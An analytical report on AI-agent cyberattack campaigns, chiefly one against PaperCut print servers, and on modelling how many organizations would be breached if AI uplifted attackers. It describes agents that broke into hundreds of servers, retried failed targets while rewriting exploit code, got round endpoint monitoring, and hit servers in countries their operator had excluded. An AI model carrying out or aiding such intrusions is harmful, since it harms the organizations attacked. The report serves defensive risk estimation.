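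The full campaign began at 8:30 UTC the next morning. Hundreds of agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of September 2, they had broken into at least 440 servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise linked those servers to 395 named organizations.

Many of the owners may have been following a reasonable patching policy. PaperCut released its first emergency patch less than five days before the full campaign began, and those days included a weekend. An organization with a 14-day patching deadline, which 73% of large British businesses say they have, would still have had more than nine days left. The first patch also had a hole, which researchers at the security company watchTowr found within a day, according to watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day*. PaperCut released the third emergency patch eight minutes before the agents started their main run,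 according to the timestamps in its *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026).

Of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations that Huntress tracks, 47% were running version 23 or older. PaperCut never patched those versions, so their owners had to upgrade. But every owner could have let only trusted addresses connect to the server on the first day, which was PaperCut's most urgent advice. The victims therefore included organizations with ordinary or even good patching habits that had left one server open to untrusted addresses.

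### Why 3% is a minimum

GreyNoise published figures for how far the attacker got, by industry. The table combines all the industries other than education.

| Furthest stages reached | All servers | Education | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold | 440 | 204 | 236 |
| Credentials collected | 280 (64%) | 129 (63%) | 151 (64%) |
| System or domain secrets collected | 147 (33%) | 67 (33%) | 80 (34%) |
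| Takeover | 12 (3%) | 7 (3%) | 5 (2%) |

Education accounted for 46% of the servers, but GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base rather than to the attacker preferring schools. Once the attacker was in, educational institutions did about as well as other organizations, which is a little surprising given how slowly the sector patches. This suggests that education may stand out because of how many systems it exposes, although the two groups had only seven and five takeovers, too few to compare.

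The 3% takeover rate is low given how useful a PaperCut server is to an attacker. On Windows, the server software runs with the machine's highest privileges by default, and owners usually connect it to the system that manages the whole organization's accounts. By comparison, CISA's human testers took over at least four of the five organizations whose exercises it described in detail.

But the attacker sometimes waited several days after breaking in before taking over a network, a delay GreyNoise attributes entirely to the attacker's inaction. The takeovers themselves took the agents between 5 and 144 minutes, and seven minutes at one American high school. An organization that still controlled its network when GreyNoise last looked may have resisted an attempt, or the attacker may not have tried to take it over yet.

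The attacker took over 8 of the 78 organizations breached in the first hour, or about 10%. The same rate across all 440 servers would have produced about 45 takeovers. The attacker may have started with easier targets or paid less attention to the later ones. The attacker also obtained system or domain secrets from a third of the servers. Some of those secrets could be used for a later takeover, so the eventual rate could have been well above 10%.

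GreyNoise's timeline includes a takeover at the first Australian victim on August 31, but its table of takeovers by country lists none in Australia. The total may therefore be 13.

In the 12 takeovers, the agents succeeded in one of three ways:

- They found a powerful account's credentials on the print server.
- They used two Windows flaws from 2021 that the organization had never patched.
- They didn't need to do much, because PaperCut was running with domain administrator rights or on the machine that controls the domain.

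An organization could have prevented the second by installing an update that was almost five years old, and the third by giving its print software fewer rights, neither of which is an advanced defense.

### How many servers resisted the attack?

To know how hard PaperCut's customers were to breach, we would need the number of servers the agents attacked without success. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by Blackpoint, another security company, nearly provides it. Blackpoint stopped an attack on a customer's PaperCut server, traced it to the attacker's machine and found the campaign's files there.

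The broadest target list contained 4,107 internet addresses. One run on September 1 had 517 targets, and a file from the same day sorted 291 failures by cause. It is tempting to combine these with GreyNoise's total of 440:

| Calculation | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|
| 440 victims out of 4,107 addresses | 11% |
| 517 targets minus 291 failures, out of 517 | 44% |
| 440 victims out of 517 targets | 85% |

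None of these is a real success rate. The attacker's programs still had to check which of the 4,107 addresses were reachable and running PaperCut. The 517 had already passed some of those checks, so they were more likely to be vulnerable than a typical server. The 440 accumulated over three days from lists that changed as the attacker added new servers and removed finished ones. Blackpoint doesn't say that all 291 failures came from the run with 517 targets, but subtracting them leaves 226, which is close to the roughly 223 break-ins that GreyNoise counted by the end of that day.

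"Failure" also meant something different to the attacker than it would to a defender:

| What went wrong | Targets | Did the attacker have a foothold? |
|---|---|---|
| The attack ran, but the expected result didn't come back | 161 | Unclear |
| Commands ran, but the attacker couldn't create an administrator account | 60 | Yes |
| The server didn't accept a change that the attack needed | 56 | Probably not |
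| The connection timed out | 12 | Probably not |
| Other | 2 | Probably not |

In at least 60 of the 291 cases, the attacker had already compromised the server. These include 19 where Windows denied the attacker permission, at least 17 where the server couldn't reach the organization's domain, and seven where the attacker sent a Windows command to a server running a different operating system, which hardly counts as a defense. If all 291 failures came from the run with 517 targets, counting the 60 as footholds would raise its success rate from 44% to 55%.

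Rapid7 (2023) found fewer than 2,000 vulnerable PaperCut servers on the internet in April 2023. Shadowserver later counted just over 1,100 exposed PaperCut servers, vulnerable or not, as Dataconomy reported. If the number exposed in August 2026 was between those two, the agents broke into 22% to 40% of the PaperCut servers they could reach. This estimate is weak because the number may have changed a lot since then, and it could have been larger, given that the attacker's list had 4,107 addresses. But it suggests that the campaign broke into a substantial share of the exposed servers, and that the total of 440 was limited partly by how many there were to attack.

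### Which defenses held?

The clearest successes were simple barriers. A web firewall, which filters requests before they reach a server, stopped the agents at one organization. The agents could not have reached anyone who had already restricted access to trusted addresses. By September 10, PaperCut reported that most customers had restricted access this way or installed a patch, and that new compromises had slowed considerably.

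Monitoring software on the victims' machines blocked some of the programs that the attacker used to collect credentials, but the project's files recorded the problem and ideas for getting around it. Later versions of the programs collected less data at a time. Blackpoint's customer did better because someone responded to the attack while it was happening.

By the end of July 2026, the attacker in a third campaign had given an AI agent the job of choosing and attacking targets. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could examine the operation because the agent had accidentally put its own files online. According to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, the attacker tried more than 460 targets, using both autonomous and manual methods, and Unit 42 could confirm only three victims.

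The agent working alone broke into none of them, and the attacker broke into all three by hand. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* attributes both failed autonomous attempts to how the owners had configured the targeted programs. One had automatic login turned off, and the other required a login for the pages the agent needed. Unit 42 said the attempts failed narrowly and thought that targets with weaker default settings would have fallen.

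The three success rates are not directly comparable because the attackers used different flaws and screened their targets differently. In each case, whether an organization fell depended on ordinary measures: a strong password, a required login or a restriction on who could connect. These measures might not have stopped a person with a new exploit and a month to spend on one organization.

However, attackers may already be less likely to move on after a failure than the January attacker was. The PaperCut attacker's programs could retry failed targets up to 100 times, and the agents changed the code between attempts. Several servers accepted only encrypted connections, and after one correction to the code, the next pass completed the attack on eight more targets. An organization that survives the first attempt because of a bug in the attacker's code may still be easy to breach, and it has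 little time to improve its defenses if an agent can fix the bug the same day.

### What did AI add?

Criminals had attacked PaperCut servers on a large scale before AI agents could help them. In March 2023 PaperCut patched a flaw that also let outsiders run commands without logging in. Attacks began in mid-April, and by early May a ransomware gang called Bl00dy had stolen data from educational institutions and encrypted their systems, according to CISA's *Malicious Actors Exploit CVE-2023-27350 in PaperCut MF and NG* (2023). SecurityWeek (2023) reported that the Cl0p ransomware operation and Iranian state hackers used the flaw as well.

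The two episodes are similar, which is a good reason not to attribute all 440 break-ins to AI. Education was also the most exposed sector in 2023, with about 68% of the PaperCut servers visible in the United States. The 2026 flaws would almost certainly have attracted attackers without AI agents, since somebody was already using them on August 26. watchTowr's decoy servers recorded more than 1,000 attempts to exploit the flaws, and at least one of the intruders was a person typing commands.

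That intruder's first attempt to install a backdoor failed. The second succeeded 52 minutes later, after the intruder found and fixed the mistake. A competent person can therefore do what the agents did, but only on a few servers at once. The agents' operator could keep track of hundreds, with a record of what had gone wrong on each and what to try next. Blackpoint considers this saving of labor AI's main contribution, and found no new attack technique in the campaign.

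The most quoted figure, 11 organizations in 26 seconds, is weaker evidence than it appears. An ordinary program can attack many servers at once when it has a working exploit, and Blackpoint describes the part of the system that did this as conventional automation. Getting from an empty workspace to the first victim in four hours is more impressive, because that work included understanding the flaws, writing the exploits and testing them. But the attacker had the company's advisory and both versions of the software to work from, and looked online for exploits others had published.

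Speed probably increased the number of victims. In 2023, owners had at least two weeks between the patch and the first known attacks. In 2026, the agents started their main run before most two-week patching policies would have required any action. But the 2026 flaws were zero-days, so part of the difference is due to whoever found them first. To isolate AI's effect, we would need a victim count for a similar attacker who worked by hand on the same flaws in the same week, and nobody has published one. CISA's 2023 advisory doesn't include a victim total either.

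Researchers also differ on how much the PaperCut agents did alone. GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did the overwhelming majority of tasks autonomously, with a handful of apparent human interruptions (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, 2026). Blackpoint says its evidence doesn't show fully autonomous exploitation. Both accounts could be true if a person set the goals and occasionally stepped in while agents did most of the tasks.

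The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 servers were in those countries, including nine in South Africa. GreyNoise doesn't know why. Attackers probably can't reliably keep agents away from hospitals either, so criminals may hit some organizations they would have preferred to avoid.

### The attackers who were careless

Most of what is known about these campaigns comes from attackers' mistakes. The FortiGate attacker left plans, victims' data and programs on a publicly accessible server. The PaperCut attacker left a directory open, and Unit 42's case began when an agent published its own files. The FortiBleed database also came from an open server.

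This probably makes AI-assisted attackers look less capable than they are. An attacker who protects their own files is likely to be more careful inside a victim's network, and may take over more organizations before anyone notices. GreyNoise's sensors had recorded attacks from the PaperCut attacker's server since early July, so this attacker would have been visible even without the open directory. But those sensors only receive attacks, so they could not have shown why 291 attempts failed.

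The attackers' carelessness could also make AI look more important than it was. Researchers can see that an attacker depended on AI when the attacker leaves plans and working notes exposed, and beginners may depend on AI more and hide their files less well. Experienced groups that use AI for a few difficult steps, or not at all, rarely leave such a complete record. Some of their victims may have been running the same unpatched print servers in the same week, but no public list connects them.

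## What share of organizations would fall if AI made attackers modestly more capable?

Attackers would gain at least a foothold in perhaps 4% to 15% of organizations in a year, and would take control of the whole network in perhaps 0.4% to 3%. No published study appears to measure either share directly, so these ranges come from multiplying survey figures by estimates of how much more attackers could do with AI. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how often attackers leave weak organizations alone.

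### The nearest measurements

*Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs* (2026) is the closest thing to a measurement for small firms. It estimates how likely a neglected security task is to lead to an exposed weakness, then an attack, then a bad outcome. Its data are 281 security findings from a university clinic's free assessments of 22 small and medium-sized businesses over two years. But 22 businesses are too few to generalize from. Even if half of them were easy to breach, the share among similar businesses could still be anywhere from 28% to 72%.

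*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examines how many large financial firms suffer data breaches from AI-enabled attacks each year. It uses Verizon's counts, which cover all breaches, whether or not they involved AI. Between the last two editions of Verizon's report, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches at financial firms of every size rose from 927 to 1,300. Different organizations contribute data each year, so the fall may not be real.

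Any estimate also depends on what counts as falling. A foothold and a takeover are technical outcomes. Serious harm, in the estimates below, means that criminals encrypt systems or steal data and then demand money. They can do this without a takeover, for example by copying a customer list from one server, and some attackers take over a network and then do nothing with it.

The share also depends on the period measured. The agents that attacked PaperCut servers broke into 395 named organizations in three days. Even if only 1.4 million organizations were online, the number Bitsight scanned, that would be 0.03% of them. Over several years, the share depends on whether the same organizations fall each year. An annual share of 5% becomes 23% over five years if victims are random, but stays near 5% if they are the same each time. The ranges here are for one year and count every organization once,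 so a dental practice counts as much as a bank.

### A formula for one product

For one flaw in one product, four numbers determine the share of all organizations that fall:

share that falls = share that expose the product × share of those still unpatched when the exploit arrives × share of those that somebody attacks × share of those attacks that succeed

Each number after the first applies only to the organizations left from the previous step, so the multiplication is exact. The inputs are hard to find, and the ones in this example are only illustrative.

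Suppose 2% of organizations expose a product with a flaw, attackers try 5% of those that haven't patched it, and half of those attacks succeed. This would be a popular product, since Edwards found the median KEV flaw at about one organization in 1,000 and the most common ones at 3% to 20%. Suppose also that the exploit arrives 30 days after the patch, and that half of the remaining unpatched systems are patched every 43 days, Verizon's median time for a full fix. On day 30, 62% of the systems are still unpatched. Out of a million organizations, 20,000 expose the product, about 12,300 of those are unpatched, and attackers try about 620 and get into about 310.

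AI could bring the exploit forward to day 4, when 94% are unpatched. It could also let attackers try half of the unpatched organizations instead of one in 20. The table gives the number of victims per million organizations, using both the 43-day half-life and the slower patching rate that Lohn and Jackson chose, 1/144 per day:

| Exploit arrives | Chance of attack | Victims, 43-day half-life | Victims, rate of 1/144 |
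|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 5% | 310 | 410 |
| Day 4 | 5% | 470 | 490 |
| Day 30 | 50% | 3,100 | 4,100 |
| Day 4 | 50% | 4,700 | 4,900 |

With the 43-day half-life, having an exploit on day 4 instead of day 30 multiplies the number of victims by about 1.5. At the slower patching rate, it multiplies the number by only 1.2, because 97% of systems are unpatched on day 4 and 81% are still unpatched on day 30. Real owners probably patch more slowly than the 43-day half-life implies, because Verizon's median leaves out flaws that organizations never finished fixing. At either rate, reaching ten times as many organizations produces ten times as many victims.

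Weak passwords have to be counted separately, because software updates don't fix them. About 36% of British businesses have a VPN, and about 54% of those with fewer than 50 staff don't use two-factor authentication. The FortiBleed attackers had working passwords for perhaps a quarter of Fortinet's internet-facing firewalls. If these three figures were independent and held for every maker's VPN, attackers could log in at about 5% of businesses, or 49,000 in a million. Attacking one in 20 of those 49,000 would produce about 2,400 victims, and attacking half would produce about 24,000.

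That 5% is probably too high, since businesses with a VPN tend to be larger, and larger businesses are more likely to use a second factor. But even a fraction of that 5% would be more businesses than the number of victims in most of the software examples. Developing exploits faster wouldn't help attackers here, because they don't need an exploit.

### Many products with the same careless owners

A year brings many flaws in many products. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the shares that fall to each one, and the victims of each are random, the share that falls at least once is

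1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × …

If there are 20 products like the one above, each with an exploit that arrives on day 30 and a 5% chance of attack, attackers breach 0.031% of organizations through each product and 0.61% through at least one. If the exploits arrive on day 4 and the chance of attack is 50%, they breach 0.47% through each product and 9.0% through at least one, about 15 times as many.

If all the victims come from the same weak 5% of organizations, 0.58% of all organizations fall at least once in the first case, hardly fewer than before. In the second case, only 4.3% do, because attackers keep breaking into organizations that have already fallen. The increase is about sevenfold instead of fifteenfold. Assuming independence therefore barely changes the estimate when attacks are rare, but it exaggerates how much the share of organizations that fall would grow if attackers became much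 more active.

In practice, flaws cluster in the same organizations. Most organizations with a listed flaw in Edwards's study had several. If the groups with two to five, six to nine, and ten or more flaws averaged 3, 7 and 12, there were about 1.35 flaws per organization in the study. Scattered at random, that many flaws would have affected about 74% of organizations. They affected 35%, so a calculation that assumed independence would have overestimated the share by a factor of two.

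### Lohn and Jackson's race between patches and exploits

Lohn and Jackson's model replaces the fixed dates in the example with curves. They estimated how long developers take to write a patch, how long owners take to install it, and how long attackers take to write an exploit.

About 78% of patches exist before the flaw is public. The rest follow a Weibull distribution, a curve that allows for developers being likelier to write a patch soon after disclosure than later. With the values Lohn and Jackson fitted, half of these late patches arrive within about ten days. Installation follows the exponential curve with a rate of 1/144 per day. For exploits, they fitted a formula to a public database:

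share of flaws with an exploit after t days = 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t)

This puts the share of flaws with an exploit at 52% after 55 days and 79% after a year. Multiplying that share by the share of systems still unpatched gives the exploitable share. For flaws disclosed before a patch exists, the exploitable share peaks at 41% on day 55 and falls to 8.5% after a year. For the more common flaws that already have a patch at disclosure, the same curves give a peak of 36% around day 45.

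Lohn and Jackson then varied each curve. Writing patches instantly made little difference, because most of the delay comes from installing them. If every flaw had an exploit immediately, the exploitable share would start at 100% and fall only as owners installed patches. Making installation five times faster removed much of that extra danger. Lohn and Jackson treat the three delays as independent, although a flaw that is easy to exploit may also be easy to patch.

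The 41% is the share of systems that attackers could exploit, not the share that would fall, because the model leaves out the chance of attack. That omission makes a large difference. The formula predicts that 79% of flaws will have an exploit within a year, but attackers have used only about 2% of published flaws. Part of the gap probably arises because the database favors flaws that somebody found interesting. But most of it arises because attackers have no use for many of the exploits that exist, and a model based only on speed can't account for that.

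The same paper models phishing, which neither of the calculations above includes. Each message may fool its recipient but may also alert the defenders, so the attacker has to choose how many to send. With ordinary messages, the best number is 26, which gives a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. If AI made mass messages as convincing as ones written for a particular person, sending nine would give an 84% chance. A filter that caught a quarter of these messages would bring the chance back down to 28%. A human attacker can write nine good messages for one company, so Lohn and Jackson expect the main change to be at organizations that attackers previously didn't think were worth the effort.

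### Repeated attempts against the same target

In the formula for one product, an attack either works or fails. Agents that change their approach after a failure can try again. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that today's large-scale attacks tend to all succeed or all fail against a given target, because every attempt is nearly the same. If AI made the attempts independent, the chance of at least one success would be

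L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

where p is the chance that a single defense fails, n is the number of defenses in the attacker's way and N is the number of attempts.

If each defense fails half the time, an organization with two defenses has a 25% chance of falling to one attempt and a 94% chance of falling to at least one of ten. With ten defenses, the chances are 0.1% and 1%. Repeated attempts therefore add many more victims among organizations with few defenses.

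Lohn's own conclusion is fairly optimistic, because adding one more such defense offsets a doubling in attempts. In another version of the model, attackers learn from each failure, but defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. An organization with 15 defenses, each taking about 20 attempts to break, could face 100,000 separate attackers with less than a 5% chance that any of them would get through. But few small businesses have 15 defenses, and fewer than half of businesses with under 50 staff do any monitoring.

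### Models of AI's contribution

The most detailed numbers come from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of AI-assisted attacks, one of which covers ransomware at businesses with 75 to 250 staff. In that model, criminals exploit a flaw in an internet-facing application, steal the company's data and encrypt its systems.

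In their scenario without AI, Murray and colleagues assume ten criminal groups of about ten people. Each group makes 200 attempts a year against companies already known to have a vulnerable application. An attempt has a 60% chance of gaining entry and then a 50% chance of running the attackers' programs. Seven more steps follow, including spreading through the network, which has a 65% chance of success. The chance of success at every step is 6.4%, which makes 128 successful attacks a year. About 30% of the victims pay.

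They then asked nine security experts, and a set of AI models playing the part of experts, how these numbers would change with AI. They tied the answers to two sets of hacking tasks: Cybench, which comes from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies paid researchers to find. The AI-simulated experts' most likely values give this picture:

| | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that can do all the tasks |
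|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of complete success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | about 280 | about 620 |

Successful attacks rise by a factor of 2.2 in the second column of results and 4.9 in the third. The Astra models are probably closer to the third column. These figures come from multiplying most likely values, which is crude. When Murray and colleagues instead drew each value from a range, the chance of success with late-2025 AI varied from 0.4% to 15%.

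The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities for the individual steps, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many criminals would take part and how many attempts they would make. The simulated experts' answers to these questions were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed most with each other about quantities. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

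Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and they left out how defenders might respond. They also estimate the number of attacks rather than the share of organizations that would fall, so their results are more useful for estimating how fast that share might grow than where it starts.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also assumes that AI gives defenders no help, so it treats its estimate of harm as an upper bound. But it adds AI-driven attacks as a fraction of today's number of attacks, which could be far too low if AI agents worked without people, so the estimate could be too high or too low. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, that would combine an AI model's test results with evidence about the world. Someone would still have to supply the probability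 that attackers pick a given kind of victim.

### A range for each outcome

Starting from what already happens is safer than multiplying four guesses together. In the latest British survey, 3% of businesses reported a cyber crime other than phishing in the past year, a rough proxy for the share where attackers gained a foothold. About 0.6% were victims of a ransomware crime, a proxy for serious harm. Both figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and the 3% includes some crimes in which attackers never gained a foothold.

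The survey doesn't measure takeovers, so this estimate relies on the chance that a foothold leads to one. That chance was about 10% among the PaperCut victims breached in the first hour. In Murray and colleagues' model without AI, an attacker who has gained entry has a 19% chance of going on to run programs, gain higher privileges, explore the network and spread through it. If 10% to 20% of footholds lead to takeovers, about 0.3% to 0.6% of businesses would already suffer a takeover each year.

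The low end of the range assumes that AI only makes exploits arrive earlier, which multiplies the number of victims by 1.2 at Lohn and Jackson's patching rate. The high end is a factor of five, about what the table from Murray and colleagues gives for AI that can do all the tasks. Verizon's data give a similar number by another method. If breaches that begin with an exploit, now 31% of the total, became ten times as common and nothing else changed, there would be 3.8 times as many breaches overall.

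| Outcome in one year | Now, roughly | With modest automated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | 3% | 4% to 15% |
| Takeover | 0.3% to 0.6% | 0.4% to 3% |
| Serious harm | 0.6% | 0.7% to 3% |

The high-end estimate for footholds can be checked against the share of organizations that are easy to break into. Bitsight found a KEV flaw at 35% of organizations, and at the upper end of the estimate, the agents broke into very roughly 40% of the PaperCut servers they could reach. Multiplying the two gives 14%. Adding the 5% of organizations with passwords that attackers could use brings the total to 19%, if the groups don't overlap. If attackers tried every organization in the world once, they might therefore gain a foothold in something like a fifth of them.

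This check also suggests a limit on how much the number of victims could grow. If 19% of organizations would fall to an attack and 3% fall in a year, attackers already reach about one in six of the vulnerable ones each year. Reaching all of them would multiply the number of victims by about six. A tenfold increase is possible among users of one product that attackers mostly ignore today, but it is hard to see how that could happen across the whole economy unless AI also made well-defended organizations easier to breach.

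The true share of organizations that are easy to take over could be lower or higher than 35%. Some of the organizations counted may have had other protections, or fixed the flaw before anyone tried to use it. Edwards found that 85% of organizations with more than 50,000 employees had at least one listed flaw during the year, which he attributed to the size of their networks and not to poor security. Clearly, fewer than 85% of these organizations are easy to take over. The true share could also be higher than 35%, because Bitsight's scans missed most of the catalog, as well as stolen passwords, undisclosed flaws and employees who click on malicious links.

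Counts of actual victims, by contrast, are too low because they miss organizations that don't know about an intruder or don't report one. The PaperCut total also leaves out organizations that were equally weak but used different print software.

The ranges apply mainly to small businesses, because most businesses are small. Among British businesses with 250 or more staff, 6% reported a cyber crime other than phishing, down from 15% a year earlier. Multiplying 6% by the same factors gives 7% to 30%, but the high end is less plausible for these larger businesses because, in Murray and colleagues' models, more criminals target small firms as AI improves, while the number targeting large firms changes little.

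### What moves the result most

| Input | Plausible range | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organizations exposing the product | 0.1% to 20% | 200 |
| Share unpatched when the exploit arrives | 62% to 94% | 1.5 |
| Chance of attack | 5% to 50% | 10 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 20% to 40% | 2 |
| Chance that a foothold leads to a takeover | 3% to 80% | 27 |

Exposure has the widest range, but only because some products are far more common than others, and AI doesn't change how many organizations run a particular mail server. Of the inputs that AI could change quickly, the chance of attack matters most for footholds, but what happens after the foothold matters even more for takeovers. The table's lowest value for that step is the PaperCut attacker's overall rate, and the highest comes from CISA's skilled human testers, who took over four of five organizations.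 If AI agents matched those testers everywhere, a 15% foothold rate would mean a 12% takeover rate, four times the high end given above. That would be more than a modest improvement, but agents have already taken over the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network in every run they finished.

The time to exploit gets the most attention but has the smallest effect on the share of organizations that would fall. It is also the easiest input to measure, whereas nobody publishes how many organizations attackers considered and passed over.

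### Are most weak organizations safe because nobody bothers?

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that many organizations are already easy to breach and have escaped only because skilled attackers are scarce. These "trailing-edge organizations," as they call them, run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. Spending little on defense may have been rational for them, since an attack was unlikely. Murphy and Stone cite internal records of the ransomware group Conti, which was advertising jobs that required a lot of training, as a sign that a shortage of people limited its attacks.

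Murphy and Stone's main example is Equifax, the American credit agency. In March 2017 it received a warning about a flaw in software it used for web applications. It patched the applications it knew about within days but missed one in an old part of its network. Attackers broke in two months later, and by the time the company noticed, 76 days after that, they had stolen records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight serious problems with how Equifax handled patches. Murphy and Stone note that with less motivated attackers, the old server might have gone unnoticed until somebody replaced it.

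Murray and colleagues' labor estimates support this view. They see no shortage of victims, since the world has tens of millions of small and medium-sized businesses. But they estimate that an attempt takes about five days of one person's work on average, mostly spent choosing victims and working inside the network by hand. They judge that a ten-person group can manage about three attempts a week. If AI cut five days to half a day, the same group could make about 30 a week. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) predicts that automated campaigns will hit small firms that nobody would have chosen individually.

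The opposing view is that attackers are limited more by a shortage of victims who will pay than by a shortage of time. In 2017, the self-spreading program WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom for each, but its operators received only about $250,000, or around a dollar per computer. Murphy and Stone also cite Herley, who concluded that attackers choose victims they are likely to make money from. Attackers still have to negotiate ransoms and launder the proceeds. The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study expected the number of attempts per group to rise by only a quarter, partly because more attacks would attract the police and partly because the groups lacked the infrastructure.

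AI may weaken some of these limits. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that criminals came to rely on ransomware because working out what each victim's data was worth took too much labor. An agent that can read thousands of documents could find the one contract or medical file that a small firm would pay to keep private. This is a prediction, and the PaperCut attacker's behavior doesn't show whether it is right. The attacker collected credentials from most of the 440 servers but is known to have taken over only 12 organizations. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker planned to hand the access to other criminals or use it for theft or ransomware.

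Some criminals may also hold back to avoid provoking a government. Murphy and Stone doubt that this restraint will last, because it is harder to coordinate among many attackers than among a few, and because attackers are bad at predicting the damage they will cause. The group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, said afterward that it hadn't meant to cause widespread shortages.

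Murphy and Stone have the better evidence on footholds. The FortiBleed and PaperCut attackers broke in wherever they could, and their victims included many organizations with little to steal. The difficulty of making money probably does limit serious harm, which is why the high end of the estimate is 3% for serious harm but 15% for footholds. But it limits only attackers who want money. The US government attributed WannaCry to North Korea, whose motive is still unclear, and the attack caused more than $4 billion in losses, about 16,000 times what it earned.
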